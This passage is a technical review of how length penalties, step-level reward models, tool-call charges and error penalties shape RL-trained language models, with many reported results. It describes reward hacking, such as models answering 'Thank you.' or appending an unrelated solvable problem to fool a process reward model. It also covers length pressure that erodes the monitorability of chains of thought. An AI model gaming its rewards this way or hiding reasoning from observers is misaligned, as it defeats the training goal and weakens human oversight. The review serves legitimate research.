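| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% | 74.4% | 8,714 |

The plain penalty had almost halved answer length before it did any harm on average, so stopping early would have avoided most of the damage. The collapsed model also scores worse on the reward as written. Each answer's length is compared only with those of other answers from the same model, so σ(z) averages about 0.5 whether the answers are long or short, and a correct answer earns about 0.9 on average. At the accuracies in the table, the earlier checkpoint would earn about 0.74 per question and the collapsed model about 0.62. Making every answer ten times shorter doesn't raise the reward, but each update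 still favours the shorter answers in the group, and the average length they are compared with keeps falling. Both sides can cite this result, because the collapse is a failure of training that this type of penalty encourages.

GRPO-λ may be stable partly because it applies less length pressure. It penalises a fifth of the questions, so 100 steps apply roughly as much pressure as 20 steps of the plain penalty, which didn't fail until after step 40. However, Dai and colleagues also found that GRPO-λ's answers on one benchmark settled at around 5,000 tokens instead of shrinking further, which weaker pressure alone wouldn't explain.

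Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, looked at timing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles involving two to eight people. With the Kimi reward in place from the start, the answers quickly became very short and accuracy was unstable or fell. Their own method, Short-RL, penalises an answer only if it meets three conditions:

- the answer is correct;
- it is longer than the shortest correct answer in its group by more than a set margin, which was 200 tokens for the puzzles;
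- the accuracy of the current batch is close to the best so far (within 5 points for the puzzles).

The last condition turns the penalty off when accuracy drops, so the model has time to recover. Correct answers within the margin all earn the same reward, which keeps GRPO from magnifying tiny differences in length. The table shows results for the puzzles and for one of three sets of mathematics experiments.

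| Training | Puzzle accuracy | Tokens | Mathematics accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 79% | 2,632 | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Kimi reward, added after ordinary training | 82% | 763 | 46.8% | 1,678 |
| Sigmoid penalty | 68% | 843 | 35.5% | 1,537 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 535 | 48.0% | 1,700 |

The Kimi reward caused a collapse when applied from the start but did little or no harm when added later, which is good evidence that timing matters. This also counts against Lee and colleagues' view that a length term on wrong answers causes the collapse, since the Kimi reward has one in both cases. Arora and Zanette's 2025 sigmoid penalty is the same kind that Dai and colleagues used in their experiment. It lowered the mathematics score by almost 12 points, though answers were nearly the same length as with Short-RL, so short answers alone can't explain the loss. Because Short-RL introduces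 its three conditions together, the table can't show which helped most.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, blame the way a length penalty interacts with wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer of length ℓ earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong one earns 0. If a share p of the group is correct, and the correct answers have average length L̄, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct answer's advantage is

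(1 − p) − γ(ℓ − pL̄).

Peng and colleagues object that this compares the answer's length with pL̄ instead of L̄. If a quarter of the answers are correct and they average 8,000 tokens, the baseline is 2,000 tokens, and every correct answer looks too long. Peng and colleagues call this a diluted baseline and expect it to do the most harm on hard questions, where p is small.

The effect is milder than it sounds. For a correct answer of average length, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − γL̄). If the length penalty on such an answer is 0.1 points, dilution weakens the incentive to be correct by 10 per cent. Both standards of comparison give the same gap between a short correct answer and a long one. If only one answer in the group is correct, its advantage is positive at any length, provided its total reward is above zero.

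Their method, DDCA, compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other. It also multiplies the length term by p, so the penalty is close to zero on hard questions. The table gives results for DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model.

| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO with a linear penalty | DDCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.9%, 1,700 tokens | 77.2%, 224 tokens | 86.9%, 672 tokens |
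| MATH-500 | 90.1%, 3,093 tokens | 89.1%, 2,036 tokens | 88.8%, 2,082 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 31.1%, 8,301 tokens | 27.5%, 6,437 tokens | 29.8%, 6,109 tokens |

The linear penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest benchmark. The same happened with a second model, whose accuracy fell from 81.2 to 76.1 per cent on GSM8K but rose slightly on AIME 2025, from 21.9 to 23.3 per cent. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that penalties mainly suppress necessary reasoning on hard questions. It fits better with the cancellation described earlier, in which groups of correct answers push the model towards brevity at full strength, however small the penalty's weight.

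Peng and colleagues also removed the parts of DDCA one at a time, using the second model. Without the multiplier p, accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 26.5 to 21.9 per cent, which is about 22 fewer correct answers out of the 480 sampled. That supports relaxing the penalty on hard questions. When they let wrong answers back into the comparison, AIME accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, and answers to MATH-500 grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens. If dilution exaggerated the penalty, as their theory predicts, the answers should have become shorter. DDCA also drops the division by the standard deviation, so its advantage over the linear penalty may come partly from a better training method.

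### Repairing the training method

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue in *DLER* that the training method is at fault. They used the simplest length penalty, *truncation*, under which an answer earns 1 if it is correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise. When they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with this reward and ordinary GRPO, its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. They identified three faults in the training and fixed them without changing the penalty.

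Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the updates noisy when most answers run over the limit. If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct and finishes in time, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer in a group that has eight. A single lucky answer therefore counts almost four times as much. Liu and colleagues divide by the spread of the whole batch instead, which lowers the ratio to just under two. This raised accuracy by about 3 points at a similar length but didn't fully restore it.

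The model's answers also became too uniform, a problem known as *entropy collapse*. GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of a token, and the model learns nothing from tokens that exceed the limit. About 1 per cent of tokens exceed it, but many of them are words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit kept the model using these words.

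The remaining fault was a lack of informative questions. At the start of training, all 16 answers to nearly half of the questions received no reward, mainly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were correct for about 40 per cent of the questions. The repaired program discards both kinds of question and draws new ones until the batch is full. With this step, answers shrank quickly and then grew again, whereas without it they settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. This may be because the new questions include more that the model can just about solve within 4,000 tokens, which rewards it for using the space. Liu and colleagues think instead that the easy questions had taught the model to be too brief. That seems less likely, because under truncation a group of correct answers has equal rewards and should teach the model nothing.

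| Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH | 93.6%, 3,999 tokens | 94.2%, 1,634 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME 2024 | 55.4%, 13,241 tokens | 55.6%, 3,230 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, OlympiadBench | 58.2%, 8,837 tokens | 60.5%, 2,592 tokens |
| Nemotron-8B, MATH | 95.4%, 3,069 tokens | 95.0%, 1,843 tokens |
| Nemotron-8B, AIME 2024 | 66.4%, 9,899 tokens | 63.5%, 3,867 tokens |

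The savings are large, and the first model lost no accuracy. But comparing a trained model with an untrained one can hide a loss of accuracy caused by the penalty, because training on mathematics improves accuracy by itself. When Peng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family with no length penalty, its average accuracy rose from 65.0 to 68.1 per cent.

The second model, Nemotron-8B, lost almost 3 points on AIME 2024 despite a looser limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the training questions, which they think were too easy for such a capable model. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down by 30 per cent, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7 per cent but used 5,013 tokens, which lost some of the savings.

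Truncation is a crude penalty, but like the budgets discussed earlier, it gives the model no reason to shorten an answer that already fits within the limit, except to leave a safety margin. Liu and colleagues combined their repairs with three other penalties and found that changing the penalty only moved the model along the same trade-off curve between accuracy and length. However, all of these penalties used a target of 4,000 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that the repairs would work with a penalty that always favours the shorter answer.

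### The same penalties with different results

Better evidence on this point comes from penalties that different teams have tried with different training methods. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used ALP, the penalty that led to training collapse in Wang and colleagues' experiments. ALP has no target length. It penalizes every token in both correct and wrong answers, and does so more heavily on questions the model answers more accurately. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with it for between 180 and 480 steps and found that accuracy peaked at intermediate lengths.

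Their training program follows the DAPO method, from which Liu and colleagues took the higher probability limit and the practice of discarding uninformative questions. Discarding questions that the model always gets right should help more with ALP than with truncation, because GRPO magnifies small differences in length when every answer in a group is correct. This is the strongest support in these studies for blaming the training method, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the models, questions and penalty weights also differed from those of Wang and colleagues.

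The sigmoid penalty has an equally mixed record. Dai and colleagues saw it fail after 40 steps at a weight of 0.2. Nohara and colleagues ran it for 480 steps at several weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy again peaked at an intermediate length. In an informal experiment on Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.4 caused no collapse in 100 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2025 held up. That experiment didn't divide by the standard deviation, so its penalty weight couldn't cancel out. It also trained only a small set of weights added to the model, which limits how far the model can drift, and its accuracy figures came from a single answer to each of the 30 questions.

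The degree of compression probably matters too. The most compressed version of Qwen3-4B used about 15 per cent of its original tokens, and attempts to compress it further damaged its abilities. Dai and colleagues' collapsed model was down to 10 per cent. Some runs that look stable may have ended before problems appeared. Lee and colleagues' runs lasted 1,200 steps, and several still looked stable at step 400.

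The task matters too, since some tasks need little written reasoning. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to detect plot holes in short stories, with a reward for correct answers and no length penalty. Its answers shrank from 400 tokens to 115 while its accuracy rose from 57 to 89 per cent on a test set of about 60 stories. On a second task, planning the next chapter of a book, similar training shortened the output by only 16 per cent. A length penalty would probably have done little harm on the first task, so a model keeping its accuracy under a penalty there is weak evidence that it would do so in competition mathematics.

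### An intermediate length is best

Nohara and colleagues' main finding helps explain why so many teams report shorter answers with no loss of performance. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 per cent using about 6,600 tokens with the ALP length penalty, but only 19.5 per cent using more than 12,000 tokens without a length penalty. They found similar peaks on other mathematics benchmarks and in programming. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalised version did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

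To find out why very long answers do worse, researchers had each model answer every question many times and measured accuracy in two ways. *Sample accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct. *Mode accuracy* is the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and gives the correct answer four times and a different wrong answer each of the other six times. Its sample accuracy on that question is 40 per cent, but the question counts fully towards mode accuracy because the most common answer is correct.

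When answers are too short, mode accuracy and sample accuracy are both low, and the model hasn't settled on any answer. People call this under-thinking. As answers get longer, mode accuracy keeps rising, but beyond a certain length individual answers scatter more widely around the correct one, and sample accuracy levels off or falls.

A model whose answers start out longer than the length that gives the best accuracy can use far fewer tokens and become more accurate under almost any penalty. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which used more than 13,000 tokens per AIME question, may have been such a model. These gains are weak evidence for a particular penalty or training method. A harder test is how the model performs once its answers are shorter than the best length.

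The choice of measure also affects how much shortening appears to reduce accuracy. Most of these studies report sample accuracy, which doesn't show any loss in mode accuracy. A user who asks once may prefer the shortened model, but the original may work better for a user who takes a majority vote over many answers. Short answers also allow more attempts in the same time. Liu and colleagues' shortened 7-billion-parameter model produced 256 answers to an AIME question in about 85 seconds, and at least one was correct for 83 per cent of the questions. The original model needed 221 seconds to reach that level with 16 answers. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct answer, such as a proof checker or software tests.

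### What accuracy doesn't show

Developers also read chains of thought to check whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful, and they call a model *monitorable* to the extent that an observer can tell. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline, because they encourage models to compress their reasoning. A model could stay just as accurate while leaving out reasoning that the observer needs to see.

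Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured such a loss in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than those in the experiments above, on science questions with a length penalty on correct answers. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer and whether a person could follow it. The combined score on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. It also fell on AIME, from 3.87 to 3.63, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, from 3.96 to 3.87.

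Part of this loss was avoidable. Anwar and colleagues took the model already trained to use fewer tokens and trained it further, with a reward for reasoning that makes its final output easier to predict. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56 per cent of the lost score and gave up 20 per cent of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24 per cent of the lost score and gave up 27 per cent of the savings, which is no better than one would expect from lengthening the answers.

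A different test gave the opposite result. The experimenters who trained Qwen3-4B with the sigmoid penalty gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning disclosed that it had relied on the hint. Models with stronger compression disclosed this more often, even among answers of equal length, and two other small models showed the same pattern. The experimenters couldn't explain the result. It also depends on what counts as disclosure, since a search for words such as "professor" includes responses that mention the hint but deny using it.

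The two results are compatible, because a short chain of thought can mention that the model used a hint and still skip several steps of a calculation. A length penalty might matter little to an observer looking for improper influences, but it would matter more to one who needs to check the whole argument. The models also differ greatly in size, and neither test shows how length pressure affects a model that is trying to hide something.

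Accuracy may become an even poorer guide as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, reason better without writing anything down. If a model can solve a question silently, a length penalty can remove its visible reasoning without lowering its score. Gurung and colleagues built a system that deliberately does something similar, replacing some written steps with internal vectors that people can't read. On the plot-hole task, it was right 87.4 per cent of the time with 34 tokens, while the version that writes everything out was right 88.7 per cent of the time with 115 tokens.

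### A comparison that would settle the dispute

Each side has tested its own remedy, but nobody in these studies has varied the penalty and the training method independently on one model. An experiment that did so would need only three penalties: a per-token penalty on all answers, the same penalty on correct answers only, and truncation. Each would run under ordinary GRPO and again with Liu and colleagues' three repairs, using the same questions and the same number of steps. If the training method is at fault, all three penalties should be safe after the repairs. If the penalty is at fault, the per-token penalty should still cause collapse after the repairs, while truncation should do little harm even without them.

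The results so far suggest that both the penalty and the training method matter. Truncation lowered accuracy in Liu and colleagues' runs with ordinary GRPO, so the training method can matter even when the penalty is mild. But a better training method may not make up for a penalty that keeps favouring shorter answers for long enough, and Nohara and colleagues' runs with ALP were less than half as long as Lee and colleagues'.

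The experiment would need several seeds for each combination, because Lee and colleagues' two identical runs ended 25 points apart. Ten seeds per combination would make 60 runs, or about 2,900 GPU-hours at the 48 GPU-hours that each of Lee and colleagues' runs took. A company that trains reasoning models could afford this. The runs should continue well past the best length, and the researchers should compare models at equal lengths as well as at equal numbers of steps. They should also score every checkpoint with its own written reward, to separate failures of training from penalties that actually favour giving up. Finally, they should record mode accuracy and the disclosure of hints.

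## Empty answers and skipped steps

A system can learn to do too little even without an explicit length penalty. Many scoring methods add up scores for the parts of an output, such as the words of a translation or the steps of a calculation. If each part can only lose points, an output with fewer parts loses fewer, and an empty output may lose none. Machine translation researchers encountered this problem years before anyone trained reasoning models with length penalties.

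### Empty translations

A neural translation program writes one token at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token, including a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Programs usually add the logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so each extra token lowers the total.

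Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, including the end marker, and each has a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1.2 per cent. If the program gives a 2 per cent probability to ending the sentence immediately, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. A good translation of 40 such tokens has a probability of about 0.013 per cent.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) measured how often this happens. A sentence has too many possible translations to score them all, so most programs use *beam search*, which extends only the best few partial translations (for example ten) at a time. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a slower program that always finds the most probable translation. Because an extra token never raises the score, the program can discard any partial translation that already scores below the best complete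 one.

They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. For 51.8 per cent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The problem was worst for long sentences, affecting almost all of those above 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations that runs from 0 to 100, while the exact search scored 2.1. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows a smaller version of this effect, with BLEU peaking at ten candidates and then falling as a wider search finds translations that are too short. An empty translation can minimise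 the summed score without translating anything, and ordinary programs avoid it because they search poorly. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) recommends evaluating the model separately from the search because search errors can hide the model's flaws.

Stahlberg and Byrne call this a massive failure of the models to account for whether a translation conveys the meaning of the source. The numerical example suggests a milder reading. A model that gives the empty translation a probability of 2 per cent divides the other 98 per cent among a huge number of translations with words in them. A program that picked translations at random according to their probabilities would return an empty one only once in 50 sentences. That is still too often, but much of the problem comes from choosing the single most probable output.

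### Correcting for length

The usual remedy is *length normalisation*, which divides the total by the number of tokens. With this change, the good translation in the example scores −0.22 and the empty one −3.91. On about half the test sentences, exact search without normalisation produced translations 74 per cent as long as the human ones and scored 27.2 on BLEU. With normalisation, the length was about right and the score rose to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation fixes the length but not the model. Setting a minimum length worked less well. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were only slightly longer than that.

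BLEU itself needed a similar correction. It measures *precision*, the share of the output's words and phrases that also appear in a human reference translation, so leaving out a doubtful phrase can raise the score. Suppose the reference is "The committee will meet again on Tuesday to discuss prices". A program that writes "soon" instead of "again" matches 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 two-word phrases, 5 of 8 three-word phrases and 3 of 7 four-word phrases. The geometric mean of these four shares, which BLEU uses to combine them, is 0.66. A program that writes only "The committee will meet" matches the reference on every word and phrase, so its precision is 1.

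BLEU therefore includes a *brevity penalty*. If the output has c words and the reference has r, and c is smaller than r, BLEU multiplies the precision by e^(1 − r/c).

| Output | Precision | Multiplier | BLEU (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee will meet soon on Tuesday to discuss prices | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| The committee will meet | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The penalty also explains why exact search scored 27.2. Its output was 74 per cent of the reference length, which gives a multiplier of 0.70, enough to account for the whole drop from 37.0. The words that exact search did produce were about as accurate as those from beam search.

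BLEU compares total lengths over a whole test set, so overlong translations can make up for missing ones. Later measures deal with omissions more directly. The chrF measure also counts how much of the reference appears in the output, and COMET uses a neural network trained on human ratings of translations.

### Adding up the steps of a solution

A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. The developer then has to combine the step scores into one reward. In the table below, the PRM gives 0.9 to any step that looks fine and 0.6 to a doubtful one.

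| Output | Step scores | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Solution in four steps | three of 0.9, one of 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| Same solution in eight steps | seven of 0.9, one of 0.6 | 6.9 | 0.86 | 0.6 |

Summing the scores ranks the longest output first. Taking the lowest score or the average ranks "Thank you." first, but the average ranks the padded solution above the concise one.

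Subtracting 1 from every step score changes the sums to −0.1, −0.7 and −1.1, which reverses their order. The other two rankings stay the same. This matters because training methods usually subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the typical reward, and a program that subtracts it once per step can accidentally penalize extra steps.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe several ways such rewards go wrong. They trained three small models on about 8,000 mathematics problems with a PRM that treated each block of text between blank lines as a step. With the usual rule, which adds up future step rewards, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. The PRM gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and negative scores to faulty calculations, so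 the model learned to plan without calculating. For one trigonometry problem, it listed the identities to use but never put in the numbers.

Their remedy is to score a solution by its worst step. With this change, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps. But adding a step to a solution can never raise its score and may lower it. If each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of a bad score, a ten-step solution has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one bad step.

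The choice of baseline caused a separate problem. In one version, the training program subtracted the average step reward of the other answers once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total reward of 0.6. An answer with three steps gets 0.3, and one with ten steps gets −0.4. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines. That step could be extremely long, and the PRM could no longer check the reasoning piece by piece. Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a baseline that doesn't depend on how many steps an answer has.

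Even with the minimum rule and the better baseline, training on the PRM alone eventually failed. Around training step 270, the PRM's reward went up while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or writing nothing. The PRM scores each step from the question and the text before it, so it can't detect that no solution will follow, and "Thank you." contains no mathematical mistake. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The model received more reward for these replies than it had when it was solving problems, so the objective was at fault.

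They prevented it by adding a reward of 1 for a correct final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 problems, chosen at random. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training stayed stable and the average benchmark score reached 53.3 per cent, compared with 49.3 for the best checkpoint from the PRM-only run and 48.3 for training on checkable answers for all 8,000 problems. Most of the improvement over the PRM-only run comes from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent. The average on the other four rose by only 0.6 points. The evidence that the added answers prevent empty outputs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raise accuracy.

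Checkable answers for a tenth of the questions were probably enough because the model cannot tell which questions those are, so it loses points on some of them if it stops solving problems. This protection could still fail if the PRM rewarded empty answers heavily enough. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's rewards in another run, training collapsed at step 365, but the model produced long, repetitive text rather than empty answers.

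### Fewer steps or more

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with marked steps, using the same kind of PRM in several ways. The number of steps rose in some cases and fell in others.

Under one rule, each of K steps earned 1/K points if the PRM marked it correct and lost 1/K if not. The model learned to put its whole solution in one step. The likely cause is again the baseline, because the program subtracted the average step reward from each step's reward before adding them up. With an average of 0.1, a correct one-step solution keeps 0.9 points, while a correct ten-step solution keeps none. Rahman and colleagues explain the behavior by noting that one correct step earns a full point while each step of a longer solution earns only a fraction. This can't be the whole explanation, because ten correct steps at a tenth of a point each also add up to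 1.

Another rule gave 0.6 points if the PRM accepted the whole solution and added 0.4 times the share of correct steps. Under this rule, the number of steps grew steadily. The model used 19 steps on one problem at training step 80 and 39 steps at training step 270, when it was splitting simple additions into several parts. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7 to 97.4 per cent, which adds about 0.01 points. GRPO can magnify this tiny gain, as it does small differences in length. This rule gave the worst test accuracy of the four rules compared.

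A solution with a single correct step would also have had a perfect share, so averaging doesn't always favour longer solutions. For a model that already writes 19 steps, adding a few trivial ones is a smaller change than merging all 19 into one.

The simplest rule used only the PRM's judgement of the whole solution, so the model could not gain reward by changing the number of steps. With a PRM that explains its judgements, this rule led to an average score of 41.1 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 38 per cent for training on known answers. Strict format requirements were still necessary because, without them, the model learned to add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM then marked that solution correct instead, and accuracy on the real problems fell to almost zero.

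### Charging for tool calls

Language models can also work as *agents* that call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs Python code. Each call takes time and may cost money, and agents rewarded only for correct answers often call tools for trivial sums. Developers therefore penalize calls. An agent can avoid the penalty by never calling a tool, so penalties might also stop agents from using tools they need.

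If the penalty for each search is 0.1 points, a search is worth making only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. An agent that still writes poor queries may therefore stop searching before it learns to write useful ones. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning When Not to Act* that strong early penalties could have this effect, but they don't measure it.

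Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, first tried adding a separate reward for making few calls to the reward for a correct answer. They report that the model earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly, but give no figures. They then multiplied the two rewards instead. In one version, a correct answer with m calls earns

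cos(mπ/(2m + c)),

where c is the maximum number of calls, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If c is 4, a correct answer earns 1 point with no calls, 0.87 with one and 0.71 with two. Giving up therefore never pays. The agent may still skip a useful search, however. If one search raises the chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent, the expected reward falls from 0.80 to 0.78.

Chen and colleagues reduce the penalty for extra tool calls on hard questions. A correct answer that uses one call more than necessary keeps 43 per cent of its reward if nine out of ten attempts at the question succeed, but 94 per cent if only one in ten does. Their program also forbids tools in at least 2 of the 16 attempts at each question, which shows whether the model can answer without them.

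GRPO magnifies small penalties, so a correct answer can get a negative advantage just because it used more tool calls than the other correct ones. To prevent this, *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) calculates separate advantages for correctness and tool use, and caps the second so that it can't outweigh the first. It also penalizes tool calls only in correct answers, and only on questions that the model gets right more than a fifth of the time.

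In the table, the first number in each pair comes from a comparable model trained without a penalty for using tools. The scores for Chen and colleagues include partial credit.

| Experiment | Test | Calls per question | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Qian and colleagues, 7B model, PPO | NQ | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9 → 44.6 |
| Same, 3B model, PPO | NQ | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3 → 35.5 |
| Same, 3B model, GRPO | NQ | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4 → 44.4 |
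| Same, 7B model, GRPO | 2Wiki | 2.52 → 0.94 | 34.0 → 31.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B model | four search tests | 2.87 → 2.08 | 46.8 → 51.6 |
| Fang and Sun, 7B model | GSM8K | 0.83 → 0.02 | 91.0 → 92.8 |
| Same | AMC 2023 | 1.44 → 1.02 | 74.7 → 72.3 |
| Same | AIME 2024 | 2.02 → 1.45 | 33.8 → 37.1 |

GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, was the only test on which the agents almost entirely stopped using tools. They didn't need tools there, so this looks like an intended saving. When Fang and Sun disabled the tools, their model still beat the ordinary one by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so it had become better at working without them.

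The clearest drop in score was on NQ, a large set of factual questions, when the 3B model was trained with PPO, a method that learns to predict rewards. The same model also made about one call per question when it was trained with a slightly different penalty and GRPO, which compares a group of answers instead, but it scored almost 9 points higher. Since the model could score higher with about the same number of calls, the penalty alone can't explain the drop.

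On 2Wiki, where questions need facts from several documents, the 7B model trained with GRPO made less than one call per question and lost 3 points. With PPO it still made almost two calls and improved from 32.6 to 36.3 per cent. This is consistent with the GRPO model having stopped making searches it needed, though the two runs differed in other ways too. The evidence from competition mathematics is weaker. In Wang, Qian and colleagues' experiments with Python, two models together solved 30 of 120 AIME problems with the penalty on calls and 33 without it. With the penalty, they made at most about half as many calls.

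Fang and Sun also tested their charge on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the cap, adding it directly to the reward. Calls on AIME 2025 fell from 0.97 to 0.27 per question, and the model solved 6 of the 30 problems instead of 8. On AIME 2024 it solved 9 instead of 8, so the total fell by only one. More seriously, the updates became enormous near training step 1,100 and training collapsed. With the cap, the model solved 18 of the 60 problems, compared with 16 with no charge, and used fewer tools than it did with no charge.

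*Act Wisely* (2026) describes the opposite problem with a combined reward. A strong penalty discourages calls that hard tasks require, while a mild one has almost no effect because differences in correctness dominate the advantages. A mild penalty has this weakness only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Like Fang and Sun, *Act Wisely* keeps the two signals separate until the final training loss.

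Another approach is to penalise only unnecessary tool calls. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a second language model judges from the question whether a competent model would need the tool. This removes the incentive to avoid useful tools as long as the judge is right, but an agent could learn to avoid any kind of call that the judge regularly misclassifies as unnecessary. *ToolSciVer* (2026) instead penalises malformed and failed calls, varies the size of the penalty with the fault, and reports smoother training than with a coarser penalty. An agent could also avoid these penalties by making no calls.

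Agents can stop using tools even when tool use isn't penalized. *ParaVT* (2026) reports that a video-analysis model went from 2.5 tool calls to none within seven training steps under ordinary GRPO. The model often formatted its output incorrectly, so if format errors lowered its reward, answering without tools may have been safer. Penalizing the model for skipping tools kept it using them, but its formatting remained poor.

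Rewarding tool use can lead to overuse. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), the share of attempts with at least one tool call rose from about 20 to 100 per cent, but accuracy improved only marginally. Yet removing the tools from the start of training lowered the final accuracy, even though the trained model rarely used them. A low number of calls at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the tools were useless, and a penalty that ends tool use too early could do harm that the final call count wouldn't show.

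## Abstaining, refusing and claiming less

A reward can also penalise errors or harm. A language model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no factual errors, and one that refuses every request helps nobody do harm, so not answering is the easiest way to avoid either penalty. It is also sometimes the right response, because a wrong answer can be worse than none.

### When "I don't know" scores best

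Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average by answering. That is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A designer can therefore choose the confidence threshold t first and set the penalty to match:

L = t/(1 − t).

Answering then raises the expected score only when p exceeds t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is never more than 70 per cent sure would average at most 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points per answer, so it does best by always abstaining.

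Most models are more confident in some answers than others. Suppose a model is given 100 questions and has a 95 per cent chance of being right on 30 of them, 70 per cent on 40, and 20 per cent on the other 30. The table shows its best policy at each penalty.

| Penalty | Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 70 | 56.5 | 13.5 | 43 |
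| 3 | 0.75 | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 24 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 removes 12 wrong answers and 28 right ones, which may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that current tests have the opposite problem. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. Abstaining is never the best policy, because any guess has some chance of being right. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its grading guide might still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors. Developers use these scores to select models and training methods, so they favour models that guess. On this view,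 a penalty for errors corrects an existing bias, and the designer wants some rise in abstention.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust its caution. (Their paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the correct figure of 3 in a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.)

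### Training with three-valued rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models with GRPO on factual questions from the CRAG test. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the threshold for answering was a 50% chance of being right. In a comparison run, abstentions also scored −1.

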